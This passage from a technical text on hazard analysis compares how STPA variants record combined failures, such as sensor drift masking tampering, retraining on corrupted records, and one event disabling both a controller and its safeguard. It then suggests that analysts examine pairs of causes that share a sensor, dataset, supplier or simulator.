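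| Drift hides tampering | Records both as causes of wrong feedback, usually in separate scenarios | Records tampering as a threat; drift has no hostile source or route |
| Retraining uses corrupted records | Records it if the diagram includes training, as in DeepSTPA | Records the path from historian to developer, but can't show that the records are true |
| One event disables controller and safeguard | Records it if the diagram shows the real equipment, as in STPA-SafeSec | Shows shared networks and access, but not a shared simulator or mistaken assumption |

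Zoning helps most with the last link, because a safety system in its own zone is harder to disable along with the controller.

Hazard analysis can record all four links, but the usual procedure doesn't require a team to look for them. Analysts normally write one cause per scenario, and a drifting sensor and an intruder may each look tolerable alone. Considering every pair of causes would be a lot of work, as with the spillway gate's deviations, but a team could begin with pairs that involve the same sensor, dataset, supplier or member of staff. A diagram of the real equipment will show a shared sensor, but the team will probably have to ask the developers whether they used the same simulator for the controller and its monitor.
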